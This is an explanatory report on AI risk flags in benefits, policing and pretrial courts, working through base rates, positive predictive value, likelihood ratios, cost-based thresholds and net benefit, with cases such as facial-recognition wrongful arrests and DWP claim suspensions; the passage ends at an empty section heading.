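# AI risk flags when targets are rare: thresholds, what officers are told, and the right to contest

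## What a risk flag is and what it can do to a person

A risk flag is a computer system's output that singles out a person or case for attention or action. Benefits agencies use flags to find fraudulent claims, police forces to find wanted people, and child-protection services to identify children who may come to harm. The people or cases a system is meant to find are its *targets*. Targets are usually rare, because most claimants are honest and almost nobody who walks past a police camera is wanted. In this report, an *officer* is anyone who decides what to do about a flag, such as a detective, border guard, caseworker or benefits investigator.

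The practice predates the current wave of AI. Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), has compared claims with other databases since at least 2010 and has used machine learning to score them since 2022, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which draws on 51 freedom-of-information requests. The uses have since spread well beyond benefits. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of AI that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline and scans faces in public places. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warns that people often do not know such a system has affected them and that gaps in the law can leave them without redress.

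### One case, from data to correction

Denise Pruitt is invented, but her case is realistic. She works part-time in a school kitchen, lives alone and receives a monthly housing payment. The benefits agency holds her claim form, her reported earnings and a feed from the vehicle register. In March her brother, who is between flats and sleeping at a friend's, registers his car at her address.

A model that the agency trained on old fraud cases scores her file from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles files that turned out to be fraudulent. Many of those files showed a second adult at the address of someone claiming as a single person. Hers now does too, so her score rises from 0.31 to 0.83. The system flags any file that scores at or above a *threshold*, which the agency's managers have set at 0.80, so it flags hers.

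The flag reaches an officer as a name, a score and the words "possible undeclared partner". Before the flag has any consequence, he could make a *second check*, which is a further test by a person or against other data. A phone call would probably be enough. But he has forty more flags to clear that day, and he suspends the payment, even though a colleague recently visited the home, found one person living there and left a note in the file. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence *automation bias*.

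Denise learns of the suspension from a letter that gives no reason. She rings, waits, finds out about the car, and sends in her brother's payslips, which show a different address. A second officer reviews the case and restores the money. This whole process, in which a flagged person learns of the flag, disputes it, and has it reviewed and corrected, is called *contestation*. The correction is easy to leave unfinished. The vehicle register still places the car at Denise's address, and next month's run will flag her again unless someone amends that entry or marks it as explained.

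The agency also labels her case "investigated, no fraud" in its data. It has no label for her neighbour, who scored 0.79, because nobody investigated. This is the problem of *selective labels*. An agency learns the truth mainly about the people it flagged and investigated. It knows much less about the fraud it missed, and it will train its next model on the same lopsided records.

### Three kinds of system

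Denise's flag came from a prediction. If the agency had only compared two registers, or had used a camera to pick her out of a crowd, the mistake would have had a different cause and likelihood.

*Identity matching* checks whether a person is the one on a list. Software compares a face, a fingerprint or a name with stored entries and reports the close matches. The question is factual, so ordinary evidence can often settle it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Facial recognition software ranks a large gallery of photos by resemblance, so a wrong match tends to be a lookalike. An officer who then compares the two photos by eye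 adds very little evidence that the match is correct.

In *record matching*, a program compares two databases and raises a flag where they disagree. The DWP has signed agreements to check claims against property records from the Land Registry, earnings from the tax authority and student loan data (students are generally ineligible for the main benefit, Universal Credit). The disagreement is usually real, but what it means is in doubt. Currie and Spring found that the DWP had told one requester that mismatches can come from an official's error as well as a claimant's. Either database may also be incomplete, as when the British tax authority stopped child benefit for thousands of families based on patchy travel data, an incident logged in the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025).

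*Prediction* means estimating, from how similar cases turned out, whether a person will offend or is probably committing fraud. The DWP's Advances Model, live since May 2022, scores people who ask for a loan to cover the wait for their first Universal Credit payment, which can take up to six weeks. A high score sends the application to a caseworker, who either pays it or asks for more information. Sweden's social insurance agency used a model of this kind to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud, and suspended it after the country's data protection authority stepped in, Computer Weekly reported. When a case is flagged for fraud, the fraud has either already happened or not, but an officer cannot check whether a prisoner will be violent in the future, and no amount of data will remove all the uncertainty.

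Because of these differences, an error rate for one kind of system is no guide to another. A good face matcher, working from clear photographs, wrongly flags a far smaller share of innocent people than any known predictor of fraud or violence. Yet news reports tend to call all three "the algorithm", and officials can be just as imprecise. Currie and Spring complain that the DWP's own documents often use "data matching", "risk modelling" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably. The DWP's Risk Review Team works from data matching and does not use the Advances Model, so a study of the model's accuracy would not show how accurate that team's flags are. The department has refused to release error rates for its tools.

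Language models that read case files and write summaries are newer, and they can serve any of the three purposes. A summary can suggest that two files concern the same man, that a payslip contradicts a claim, or that someone is dangerous. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI summary to every case that employers and others refer to it online. Each point in the summary cites the evidence. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, and they still review the evidence and make every decision, according to the official record quoted in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026). That record lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk.

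A summary has no score or threshold that anyone can inspect, but leaving something out of it can have the same effect as deciding not to flag. Illingworth points out that the tool's automated checks test whether the text is faithful to the passages the software retrieved, but not whether it retrieved the right ones, so a summary could miss a damning page entirely and still pass. This is inferred from the published design, and nobody has published a figure for how often it happens. Since April 2026, a similar tool at the Home office, the British interior ministry, has given officials summaries of asylum interviews. The ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 failed, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. The ministry has not published its marking form, so it is hard to know whether those 45 contained slips or serious errors. Claimants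 may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary.

### What can follow from a flag

What happens to a flagged person depends more on the organisation's rule for responding to a flag than on the software. Given the same score, one office may phone the person, while another may take action that leaves their bank account empty.

When a flag's effect is mild, an officer just takes an extra look at a file, but many such checks together can do harm. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions needlessly investigated more than 200,000 housing benefit claims that an algorithm had marked as high risk, which wasted public money and caused claimants stress.

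Risk checks can also cause delays. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, began holding telephone claims for three days while it ran an anti-fraud check, and it planned to make anyone who looked suspicious prove their identity in person. The check flagged under 1% of claims, and an internal document recorded no significant fraud among them, according to material from Senator Warren's office (2025). So most of the people who waited were never flagged.

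Suspended payments are harsher, because people who live on benefits seldom have savings. When a member of parliament asked for the totals in 2022, the DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them, as Currie and Spring note. These totals don't measure how many claimants were honest, because an innocent person who gave up, or whose review was still open, would count among the suspended. The DWP no longer routinely suspends claims that its AI flags, according to a comment published by Big Issue. In California, a contractor's software flagged 1.1 million of 10 million unemployment claims as suspicious, and the state suspended benefits on all 1.1 million, according to a complaint by the privacy group EPIC. StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint* describes the complaint. Elsewhere, false accusations of benefit fraud have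 led to bankruptcy and lost jobs.

Some flags threaten a livelihood directly. According to DBS guidance, a barred person commits an offence even by seeking the kind of work the bar covers. Almost 110,000 people are on the barred lists. Someone the DBS is proposing to bar does at least get a letter, the evidence and eight weeks to reply before the decision, whereas Denise was heard only after the money had stopped.

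A risk flag can also lead to arrest. According to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, while she was babysitting in July 2025. They held her for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, after facial recognition software linked her social media photo to a fake ID that the thief used. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, but by then she had lost her home and her car. The lawsuit also attributes part of her detention to alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have links to the technology.

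Osorio is suing too. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, ID Tech reported. The ruling does not decide the case, and the detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, his department's own policy already limited face matches to investigative leads, which suggests that a written rule can do little by itself.

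The most serious consequence of a risk flag may be the removal of a child. A risk score on a report of neglect can help decide whether a social worker visits. A visit can end with a court taking the child away, and a later apology can't undo the months the family spent apart.

Flagging fewer people can make a system less safe, because it may miss more real targets. Missing a target in child protection can leave a child with someone who beats them, and missing a bomb in an aircraft's hold is similarly serious. The DBS describes its decisions as often finely balanced, since barring or not barring affects both the person referred and everyone that person may later meet. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a guide for managers of American security programmes, calls for a frank assessment of the consequences of each type of error, including intangible ones. Missed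 benefit fraud mostly loses public money, which is one reason to tolerate more of it than of missed child abuse.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Weighing those errors requires counting them first. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are targets. Its system flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. Each person then falls into one of four groups.

| | Target | Not a target | Total |
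|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 900 true flags | 9,990 false flags | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 missed targets | 989,010 rightly left alone | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened population who are targets | All targets ÷ everyone screened |
| Sensitivity | Share of targets that the system flags | True flags ÷ all targets |
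| False positive rate | Share of non-targets that the system flags | False flags ÷ all non-targets |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who are targets | True flags ÷ all flags |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times likelier a flag is for a target than for a non-target | Sensitivity ÷ false positive rate |

The base rate in the example is 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. People misread the false positive rate more often than any other measure. A rate of 1% means that one innocent person in a hundred gets a flag, not that one flag in a hundred is wrong. The false positive rate is calculated from the middle column of the table, and the share of flags that are wrong from the top row.

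Cazares says that developers read down the table's columns, while the people who operate the system read across the top row. Developers run the system on cases where they already know the answer, and report its sensitivity and false positive rate. Operators use the top row because they see only the flags and want to know how many of them are right.

Cazares cautions that filling in the bottom row requires a definite list of people, because it includes those the system rightly left alone. When a detector is driven along a road to find buried bombs, there is no natural number of places where it correctly stayed silent, so engineers count its false alarms per metre instead. Street cameras raise a similar difficulty. A commuter who passes one twice a day could count as one person or as ten scans a week, and a false positive rate per scan will look better than the same system's rate per person.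 The example counts people and assumes each is screened once.

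## Why most flags can be wrong when targets are rare

The agency in that example has a good system by most standards, but few of the people it screens are targets. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 targets (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 other people (a 1% false positive rate). Its PPV is therefore 900 ÷ 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve flags point to someone who isn't a target.

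The system's overall accuracy would not show that most of its flags are wrong. It sorts 98.99% of people correctly, but that figure includes the huge number of people it rightly doesn't flag. A system that never flagged anybody would sort 99.9% correctly and find no targets.

### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

The same answer comes from Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity gives the share of the population who are targets and get a flag. Multiplying everyone else's share by the false positive rate gives the share who get a flag by mistake. Dividing the first result by the sum of the two gives the PPV:

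PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

With the example's numbers this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), which is 8.3% again.

The formula is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. Before any flag, the odds that a person is a target are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. After a flag, they are the flagged targets against the flagged non-targets. Writing that as a fraction and separating the terms gives:

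odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio in the example is 90, so a flag raises the odds that a person is a target from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11. The flag is strong evidence, but targets are so rare that the person is still probably innocent.

Now suppose that only 100 of the million people are targets and the software stays the same. It raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, and the PPV falls to 0.9%. Staff would notice little change, because the total number of flags falls only from 10,890 to 10,089. An agency can easily cause this problem itself by building a tool for a small group of suspicious claims and then running it on every claim. That reduces the base rate, lowering the PPV, even though the developers' figures for sensitivity and false positive rate could still be correct.

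The odds form also shows that systems with the same PPV can miss very different shares of targets. A system that flagged 9% of targets and 0.1% of everyone else would have the same likelihood ratio of 90, and so the same PPV, but it would miss 91% of targets.

### How strong a flag would have to be

The formula can also be used to work out how accurate a system must be for half its flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does this for the tools that American courts use before trial. These tools score more than a million defendants a year on their risk of reoffending, and a "high risk" label can influence whether a judge detains the person. Pollanen looks at one outcome, arrest for a violent felony while awaiting trial, which in most places happens to between 2% and 5% of those released.

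The likelihood ratio needed is the odds wanted after the flag divided by the odds before it:

likelihood ratio needed = [PPV wanted ÷ (1 − PPV wanted)] × [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate]

For a PPV of 50%, the first bracket is 1. At a base rate of 3% the second is 97 ÷ 3, so the tool must be about 32 times likelier to flag someone who will be arrested for violence than someone who won't. At a base rate of 1%, it must be 99 times likelier. Pollanen works out the requirement for several combinations:

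| Base rate | For a PPV of 25% | For 50% | For 75% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Current tools, by his estimate, manage somewhere between 2 and 6.

Pollanen acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and epidemiologists have long used it to explain why screening for a rare disease produces so many false alarms. It applies to any way of picking people out, including a judge's own hunch, so removing the software wouldn't solve the problem. He takes his 50% benchmark from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and doesn't claim that the law on detention requires it. If anything, 50% is lenient, because US federal law requires "clear and convincing" evidence of dangerousness, which federal judges in an old survey put at about 75%. Reaching 75% from a base rate of 3%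 would take a likelihood ratio of 97.

Only the estimate of 2 to 6 depends on data, and the best data come from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later arrests for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Pollanen analysed 4,743 of these defendants. COMPAS had labelled as "high risk" for violence 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for a violent offence, and 9.2% of the rest. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). Of the people labelled high risk, 47% were later arrested for violence, compared with 17.3% of everyone in the dataset, a high figure that reflects a broad definition.

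With the same likelihood ratio, the PPV would be only 12% at a base rate of 3%, and 8% at 2%. Pollanen converts these PPVs into a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court must lock up to prevent one violent offence, if detention does prevent it. At a base rate of 3%, the number is 8.5. These projections assume that COMPAS would be equally good at predicting the rarer, more serious outcome as the broad one in the Florida data, which can't be confirmed from those data.

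The evidence for other tools is less direct. Pollanen cites a review of 19 tools and a statewide check of the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool. Both report AUC, a ranking measure, and he infers from it that the tools' likelihood ratios must be in the low single digits. AUC can't determine a likelihood ratio exactly, because the ratio also depends on where the tool's threshold is set. But the gap between 6 and 32 is large enough to allow for considerable error in his estimate.

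### Why better scores and good rankings don't help

*Recalibrating* a tool makes its risk scores more accurate, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't make its flags any better at identifying who will be arrested. Recalibrating means rescaling the scores until they match what happened. If a tool gives people a 70% risk and only 12% of them go on to be arrested, the 70% becomes 12%.

Pollanen proves why in a few lines. Recalibration normally keeps people in the same order. If it does, and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.15, then a flag at 0.15 picks out exactly the same people as the old flag at 0.80. The sensitivity, the false positive rate and the ratio between them therefore stay the same.

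Moving the threshold changes who gets a flag, and a stricter threshold usually raises the PPV. But for the Public Safety Assessment, Pollanen estimates that reaching a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 3% would require a threshold so strict that the tool would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to be violent. To do better, the tool needs information that more sharply separates people who go on to be violent from those who don't. He doubts that criminal records contain it, since researchers have studied them for decades. He also argues that heavy policing further lowers the attainable PPV for the groups exposed to it.

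AUC hides the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare arrests for violence are. It is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was later arrested for violence than to a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gets 1. The 19 tools in the review had a median of 0.68 for violence, and the Public Safety Assessment scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

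The AUC always compares one person from each group, so it is the same whether the violent group is half the population or a hundredth of it. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% when half of people reoffend, 25% when a tenth do and 10% when 3% do. A court that buys the tool because of its AUC could be in any of those situations. Many validation studies still report the AUC without the PPV.

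### The offences that detention prevents

All these figures leave out what detained defendants would have done, because courts learn who gets arrested again only among the people they release. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, some violence that would have happened never shows up in the data, and the true base rate is higher than 3%. This is another form of the selective-labels problem, and Pollanen regards it as the best objection to his argument. He gives three replies, some stronger than others.

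He says that a judge needs to know how likely violence is if this defendant goes free, and that re-arrests among released people measure exactly that. They do so for defendants like the ones judges release, but applying them to other defendants is extrapolation. He accepts that released people are probably safer and that the true base rate may therefore be higher, and he calls his analysis conservative for this reason. The opposite is true, because a higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio a tool needs. The figure of 32 is therefore too demanding, and the mistake favours his own conclusion.

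His next reply, about the size of the effect, is much better. The economists Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, whom he cites, compared defendants assigned by chance to strict judges with those assigned to lenient ones. Releasing the borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Even if the true base rate were 6%, double the observed one, a tool would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to reach a PPV of 50%. The economists' finding doesn't cover people whom every judge would detain, but a rough calculation suggests how dangerous those people would have to be for existing tools to reach that PPV. A tool at the top of Pollanen's range, with a likelihood ratio of 6, needs a base rate of 14%. Suppose that courts detain a quarter of defendants and that 3% of the rest are arrested for violence. The overall rate would reach 14% only if nearly half of the detained group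 would have committed a violent felony and been caught for it, which is hard to believe. For COMPAS, with its ratio of 4.3, the share would have to be two thirds.

Detention may distort the likelihood ratios too, and he doesn't address this in his replies. If judges hold the people with the most alarming records, researchers can test a tool only on those who are left, who are more alike and so harder to tell apart. The tool will then look weaker than it is. Doubling the top of the likelihood ratio range to 12 and the base rate to 6% would produce a PPV of 43%. Both corrections are generous guesses, and the flag would still be wrong more often than right, but by a much smaller margin.

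The last reply poses a dilemma for the tools' defenders, but it is less convincing than it sounds. If detained people are far more dangerous, judges can evidently spot them without an algorithm. If the algorithm does badly on released people, where anyone can check it, there is little reason to trust it on detained people. But many of those judges had seen a risk score, so the tool may explain some of their success. A tool is also likely to do badly on released people because the easy cases have already been removed from that group. The dilemma puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the tool, which seems fair, but it adds no evidence about the tool's accuracy.

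So the bound survives the objection, mostly because of the second reply, and the true requirement is probably somewhat below 32.

### Why face matching can escape the problem

Most flags can be right even when targets are rare. For example, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, parks vans with cameras in busy streets and compares every passing face with a watchlist of people whom police or the courts want, or who are under court-imposed conditions. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

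People on the watchlist were rarer here than targets are in the benefits agency example. The 2,067 correct alerts amount to about one face in 1,500. Yet 99.5% of the alerts were right, because the false positive rate was about 0.0003%, or one in 315,000, compared with one in a hundred for the agency.

The odds form shows how much that matters. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, so this calculation assumes the system missed half of the listed people who passed. The odds that a face was on the list were then about 1 to 760. The likelihood ratio was the 50% detection rate divided by the false positive rate of about 0.0003%, or roughly 157,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 207 to 1 that an alert is right. With a false positive rate of 1%, the same cameras would have produced more than 31,000 false alerts, and only 6% of all alerts would have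 been correct.

The force advertises an error rate of 0.0003% of faces. A critic could fairly say that 0.48% of alerts were wrong, a rate about 1,500 times as high. Both figures count the same ten people, but the first is a share of everyone who walked past, nearly all of whom were never likely to set off an alert, while the second is a share of alerts, which is how an officer would count them. The gap in percentage points can be even wider on a quiet day. On 3 August 2026, cameras in Cricklewood, north-west London, scanned about 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The error rate that day was 0.028% of faces and 17% of alerts.

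A limit on false alerts as a share of faces scanned can therefore be much looser than it looks. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), national guidance for British forces, advises that in most scenarios false alerts should be no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the camera. Had London's system only just met that standard, it would have raised about 3,150 false alerts in the year, and some 60% of its alerts would have been wrong. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's actual alerts were false, according to South West Londoner, a local news site. By 2025 the figure was 0.56%.

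In November 2026, an argument broke out in Australia over the denominator for facial recognition errors. Police in Western Australia had finished a five-month trial with nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces, and they gave the error rate as 0.00065%. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated it. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) reports 292 alerts in total, so about 3% of alerts were wrong. That share is more than six times London's, although the rate of wrong alerts per face scanned was only double. The rest of the difference arises because correct alerts per face were about three times rarer in Western Australia.

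A trial on Britain's railways is the extreme case. In February 2026 the British Transport Police began testing live facial recognition in London stations. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

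| Trial or deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Metropolitan Police, Jan to Oct 2026 | about 4,650,000 | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, Feb to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

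The railway trial had as low a rate of false alerts per face scanned as the Metropolitan Police, but its only alert was wrong. One error is too few to estimate the per-face rate reliably, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The absence of correct alerts is more informative. If people on the watchlist had been as common in stations as on London's streets, and as easy to recognise, there should have been more than 200 correct alerts. Either hardly any of them came through or the cameras failed to recognise them, and the published counts don't show which. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

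The London figures also need some caution. The Metropolitan Police's list for 2026 includes about 50 alerts that the force counts as true but marks as unconfirmed. If all of these were mistakes, a little over 2% of the year's alerts were false, which would still be a good result. A bigger caveat is that an alert counts as true if the person is on the watchlist, which includes people whom police only want to check on, such as registered sex offenders. In the year to September 2025, the deployments led to 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports Big Brother Watch's complaint that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. The PPV is over 99% if the target is "someone on the list", but probably below half if the target is "someone police should arrest".

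### When coincidences add up

A system that looks for rare targets can still work if its false positive rate is very low. Many screening systems count suspicious details, and their false positive rate can be much higher than intuition suggests. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how wrong it can be to assume that no innocent person could match fifteen such details by chance.

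Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, payments made and numbers called. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. If investigators named fifteen attributes in advance, the chance that an innocent person would match all of them would be 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35.

Suppose a system flags anyone who matches at least fifteen of a thousand attributes, whichever fifteen they are. There are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose fifteen attributes from a thousand, and matching any one of those sets is enough. If an innocent person has a 0.005 chance of matching each attribute, they will match five on average (1,000 × 0.005). If the matches are independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.0226% chance of matching fifteen or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system will flag about 226 of them.

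The number of false flags is proportional to the population. About one innocent person in 4,400 gets a flag, so a village might have none, while a country of 60 million would have more than 13,000. Whether false flags outnumber true ones depends on how many targets there are. If the city has 1,000 fraudsters and the system catches 90% of them, the PPV is a respectable 80%. If police are looking for the one man who committed a burglary, and he is among those flagged, the chance that any given flag is him is less than half a percent. Pollanen counts a system as unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person, a harsh test that nearly every useful screening system would fail.

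His more troubling warning is that adding data can produce more false flags. Suppose the agency buys another 1,000 attributes of the same kind and keeps the rule at fifteen matches. The average innocent person would then match ten attributes, and the chance of reaching fifteen would rise from 0.02% to about 8%. The city's false flags would increase from 226 to more than 80,000. According to the same formula, raising the rule to thirty matches would reduce them to fewer than one, but it might also miss many real targets who match fewer than thirty attributes.

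The formula assumes that the matches are independent of one another, but in ordinary life they seldom are. While Denise's brother is between flats, he may use her address for his post, phone contract, parcels and car. A system that counts suspicious details would record four, all with the same innocent cause. Such clusters make high counts more common among innocent people than the formula predicts.

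### When a low PPV is acceptable

Whether a PPV of 8.3% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the agency suspends payments on the strength of the flag, 9,990 people lose money they are owed, which is a scandal. If an officer phones each person and asks a polite question, the same PPV could be excellent, because the agency would find one target for every twelve calls, compared with one per thousand if it called people at random. At ten minutes a call, phoning everyone flagged would take one officer about a year. With a PPV of 0.9%, it would take 112 calls to find each target, and managers might decide that the officer's time was better spent on other work.

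Pollanen makes much the same distinction. He recommends that courts not rely on a "high risk" label for violence to justify confident decisions to detain when its PPV is below 20%, but his results don't rule out using the same scores for planning, or for help that doesn't take away anyone's liberty. A one-in-nine chance of violence could be a good reason to send a defendant reminders about court dates or offer treatment, but a poor reason for jail, because about eight of every nine people detained would not have been violent.

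A high PPV doesn't make harsh treatment safe either, because the few people wrongly flagged still undergo it. Of the ten people falsely flagged in London in the year to September 2025, police let four walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But in February 2024, cameras near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson for someone on the watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents, South West Londoner reports.

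## Choosing the threshold

When an agency sets a threshold, it also decides how many innocent people it will flag for each target it finds. Denise's agency chose a score of 0.80. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also stop payments to more innocent people. The agency can't choose the best threshold from data alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a fraud compared with stopping an innocent person's payments. Once someone has made that comparison, a short calculation gives the threshold.

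### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a person is a target, C_FP the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a missed target. Suppose an officer acts against everyone who has this probability. A share 1 − p of them are innocent, so the average cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the officer leaves them all alone, a share p are targets who escape notice, and the average cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

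p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse it is to miss a target than to raise a false flag. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. The usual reference is a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Charles Elkan, which also covers cases where correct decisions have downsides.

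The rule applies to probabilities, and many scores aren't probabilities. Denise's 0.83 measures how closely her file resembles old fraud cases. If one in twelve files with such a score is fraudulent, her probability of fraud is about 8%, and the agency should compare that figure with the threshold. Recalibrating the scores as probabilities shows managers which score corresponds to a 4.8% or a 33% risk, though it doesn't make the tool any better at distinguishing fraudulent files from honest ones.

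The harm from a miss is also easy to overstate. It includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the target does. If a phone call deters half of the fraudsters who receive one, failing to call a fraudster costs, on average, half of what the fraud costs.

### A threshold for each action

A phone call and a stopped payment need different thresholds because they do very different amounts of harm to an honest person. Suppose phoning an honest claimant costs £20 in staff time and worry, and phoning a fraudster saves £400. Suppose also that suspending an honest claimant's payment does £250 of harm in late fees, borrowing and distress, and suspending a fraudster's payment saves £500. These figures are invented, but they give the two ratios above.

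| Choice | Extra harm if the person is honest | Extra saving if the person is a fraudster | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone instead of doing nothing | £20 | £400 | 4.8% |
| Suspend instead of doing nothing | £250 | £500 | 33% |
| Suspend instead of phoning | £230 | £100 | 70% |

In the example of a million people, a flagged person has an 8.3% chance of being a target. That is high enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify stopping a payment. Denise's agency had one threshold and left a busy officer to choose the action, so she lost her rent money over a score that might have justified a phone call.

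The 33% threshold applies only if the alternative to suspension is doing nothing. The agency could instead phone, as in the last row of the table, which would recover most of the money with far less harm. Suspension would then save only £100 more than phoning, so the threshold rises to 70%. Whenever a mild action works nearly as well as a harsh one, officers should need much stronger evidence to choose the harsh one.

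### Net benefit

The cost rule gives a threshold for one person at a time. To judge a whole system, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, two medical researchers, proposed a measure in 2006 called *net benefit*. It counts the true flags and subtracts the false ones, after discounting the false ones by how much less they matter:

net benefit = (true flags ÷ people screened) − (false flags ÷ people screened) × p ÷ (1 − p)

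Here p is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, given by the cost rule. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the weight of one false flag relative to one true flag. At p = 5% it is 1/19, so nineteen false flags cancel out one true flag. At p = 10% it is 1/9, so nine false flags do.

The system in the example raises 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones. At p = 5%, the false flags offset 526 of the true ones, which leaves 374 per million people, a net benefit of 0.00037. The system is as useful as one that flagged 374 targets and no innocent people. At p = 10%, the false flags offset 1,110 true ones, more than the 900 it raised, and the net benefit is −0.00021. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the agency would do better to switch the system off.

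The break-even point is 8.3%, the same as the PPV, so people who disagree about whether a phone call becomes worthwhile at 2% or at 6% can still agree that this system is worth using for phone calls.

Net benefit also distinguishes between systems with the same PPV. The more cautious system from earlier, which flagged 9% of targets and 0.1% of everyone else, also had a PPV of 8.3%. At p = 5%, its net benefit is a tenth as large because it finds a tenth as many targets.

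In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) trained a model on American birth records to predict which babies would die within a year, using facts known at birth such as weight and the mother's age. They tested it on 100,000 births from the following year, of whom 561 died. At a threshold of 5%, which they chose for illustration and not as medical policy, the model flagged half of the babies who died, and about a fifth of its flags were right. Its net benefit was 0.0022, compared with −0.047 for flagging every baby. A net benefit of 0.0022 is equivalent to flagging 221 of the 561 babies who died, with no false flags.

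### Capacity, PPV floors and standards of proof

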